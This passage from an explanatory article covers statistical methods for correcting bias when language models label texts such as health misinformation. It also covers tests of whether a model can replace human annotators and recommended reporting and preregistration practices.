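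Weighting can't help if some posts had no chance of selection. The Reddit study dropped every post on which its four models disagreed, so the experts' labels contain no information about the model's errors on those posts. The same applies to a sample built from keyword searches, unless the researchers also draw some posts that don't match the keywords.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions. In simplified form, the researcher keeps the model's label for each post that no expert labelled and adds a correction to it for each post that an expert did label. The correction is the expert's label minus the model's, divided by the post's chance of selection. In the worked example, where each post had a 1 in 100 chance, a wrongly flagged post that an expert labelled gets the value 1 − 100 = −99, and a missed one gets 0 + 100 = 100. These values make no sense for a single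 post, but they average 4.2% over the corpus, and a regression that uses them has no bias from the model's errors.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 tasks. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The paper notes that the method corrects a statistical result and not the individual labels, so a moderator can't use it to identify false posts, and that it assumes the experts are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to expert labels that contain errors, which matters for health because two oncologists may disagree.

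*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes confidence-driven inference, in which researchers ask the model how sure it is of each label and send experts more of the texts it is likely to have labelled wrongly. If the confidence scores are worthless, they waste the experts' time but don't bias the estimate, because the researchers know each text's chance of selection. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, choosing texts this way made little difference compared with choosing them at random.

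Ordinary confidence intervals assume that researchers fix the number of expert labels in advance. A team that keeps checking the interval and stops labelling as soon as it is narrow enough breaks this assumption. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that remains valid when labels arrive gradually and the team can stop at any point.

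### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left the false-positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a rate of around 10%. Confidence-driven inference brought the rate down to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced it.

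However, correction raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Without correction, a study can find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers compare two health topics, each with 50,000 posts, and 4.2% of the posts on both topics contain misinformation. If the model misses misinformation in 0.4% of the posts on each topic, and wrongly flags 1.2% of the posts on one and 1.7% on the other, it will flag 5.0% and 5.5% in total. The margin of error for the difference is only about 0.3 points, so the comparison will show a statistically significant difference.

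After a correction based on 500 expert labels for each topic, the margin of error for the difference between the topics is 1.7 points, and the false finding disappears. But if misinformation really were one point more common on one of the topics, the researchers would detect this less than a quarter of the time.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. This comparison slightly favours human labels, because the reference conclusions came from the same annotators and shared any biases they had. Card still finds the result surprising, because the corrected estimates should in theory be at least as good as the human labels alone. He cites a similar study by Eddie Yang and colleagues, in which design-based supervised learning became useful only with about 800 to 1,000 labels.

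A shortage of cases probably explains part of this. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories into yes-or-no questions, so 100 labels may have included only a few examples of a category. They also had to change the settings of both methods when the estimation failed for lack of data. Health misinformation presents the same problem, because at a prevalence of 4.2%, 100 random posts contain about four cases.

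For new discoveries, Baumann and colleagues recommend random human labels alone or confidence-driven inference. They suggest the uncorrected mixture when missed effects are the greater worry, but they also call it unsuitable for rigorous inference. The mixture seems unsuitable for comparing two kinds of health content, because a researcher can't know in advance that the model errs equally on both.

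### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model labels as well as one of the people it would replace. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 random items. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees with more of the remaining annotators. The model wins against that person if the share of items on which it comes out ahead or ties is at least the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost, which is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

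Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some kind of prompt on nine of the datasets. The only medical images were photographs of skin lesions, which people had scored for signs of melanoma. The models passed when labelling colour but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry and irregular borders.

The basic test is unsuitable for rare categories. Suppose three clinicians agree on all 100 posts and find misinformation in four. A model that always answers "other" matches each clinician on 96 posts and does worse on four. The gap of 0.04 is far below the allowance of 0.2, so the model passes without ever detecting misinformation. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels.

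*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha instead. (A different Omar led the study of hospital notes.) It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. In the example above, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.49, so the model would fail. The test also works when different people have labelled different items. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

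Passing either test is weak evidence that a study's conclusions will be right. Baumann and colleagues compared the older test with their own results on five tasks. On four of them, models that matched individual annotators better also tended to lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but some models that passed still distorted the results. Both tests treat the annotators' shared judgements as correct, so a model does better on them when it makes the same mistake as most of the clinicians.

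### Newer models

Baumann and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated their hypothesis tests with models from late 2026. The closest evidence is from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, in which three political science doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same codebooks to 100 random texts from each of 14 studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and models mostly disagreed with each other on texts that the students also disagreed about.

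Better agreement with the experts should reduce wrong conclusions, since a model that matched them perfectly would cause none. But the study measured agreement, not its effect on conclusions, and its texts required no medical knowledge. *Benchmark Illusion* warns that models with similar scores can differ enough to affect scientific findings.

### What to report and what to fix in advance

In their review of 93 papers on labelling with language models, Baumann and colleagues found that 85 recommended the practice, and that 48 of those ignored validation. They ask researchers to do the following:

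- Report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, including those they rejected, and explain how they chose.
- Register the hypotheses, the statistical tests and the rules for choosing a model and prompt before the analysis.
- Run the analysis with several models and prompts, and publish all the results.
- Release the human labels, the model's labels and the code.

Registration makes manipulation harder because the researcher can no longer pick the most convenient combination afterwards. Requiring the same result from several models offers limited protection. Even when two of the seven best models had to give the same result with the same prompt, Baumann and colleagues could still produce a false positive for 61% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Another proposal is to register the analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which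 nobody could have tried in advance.

Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable combinations, and running them may be expensive. Several models can also make the same error, as they did on Reddit. Their results would then agree and seem to confirm each other, and only expert labels could reveal the mistake.
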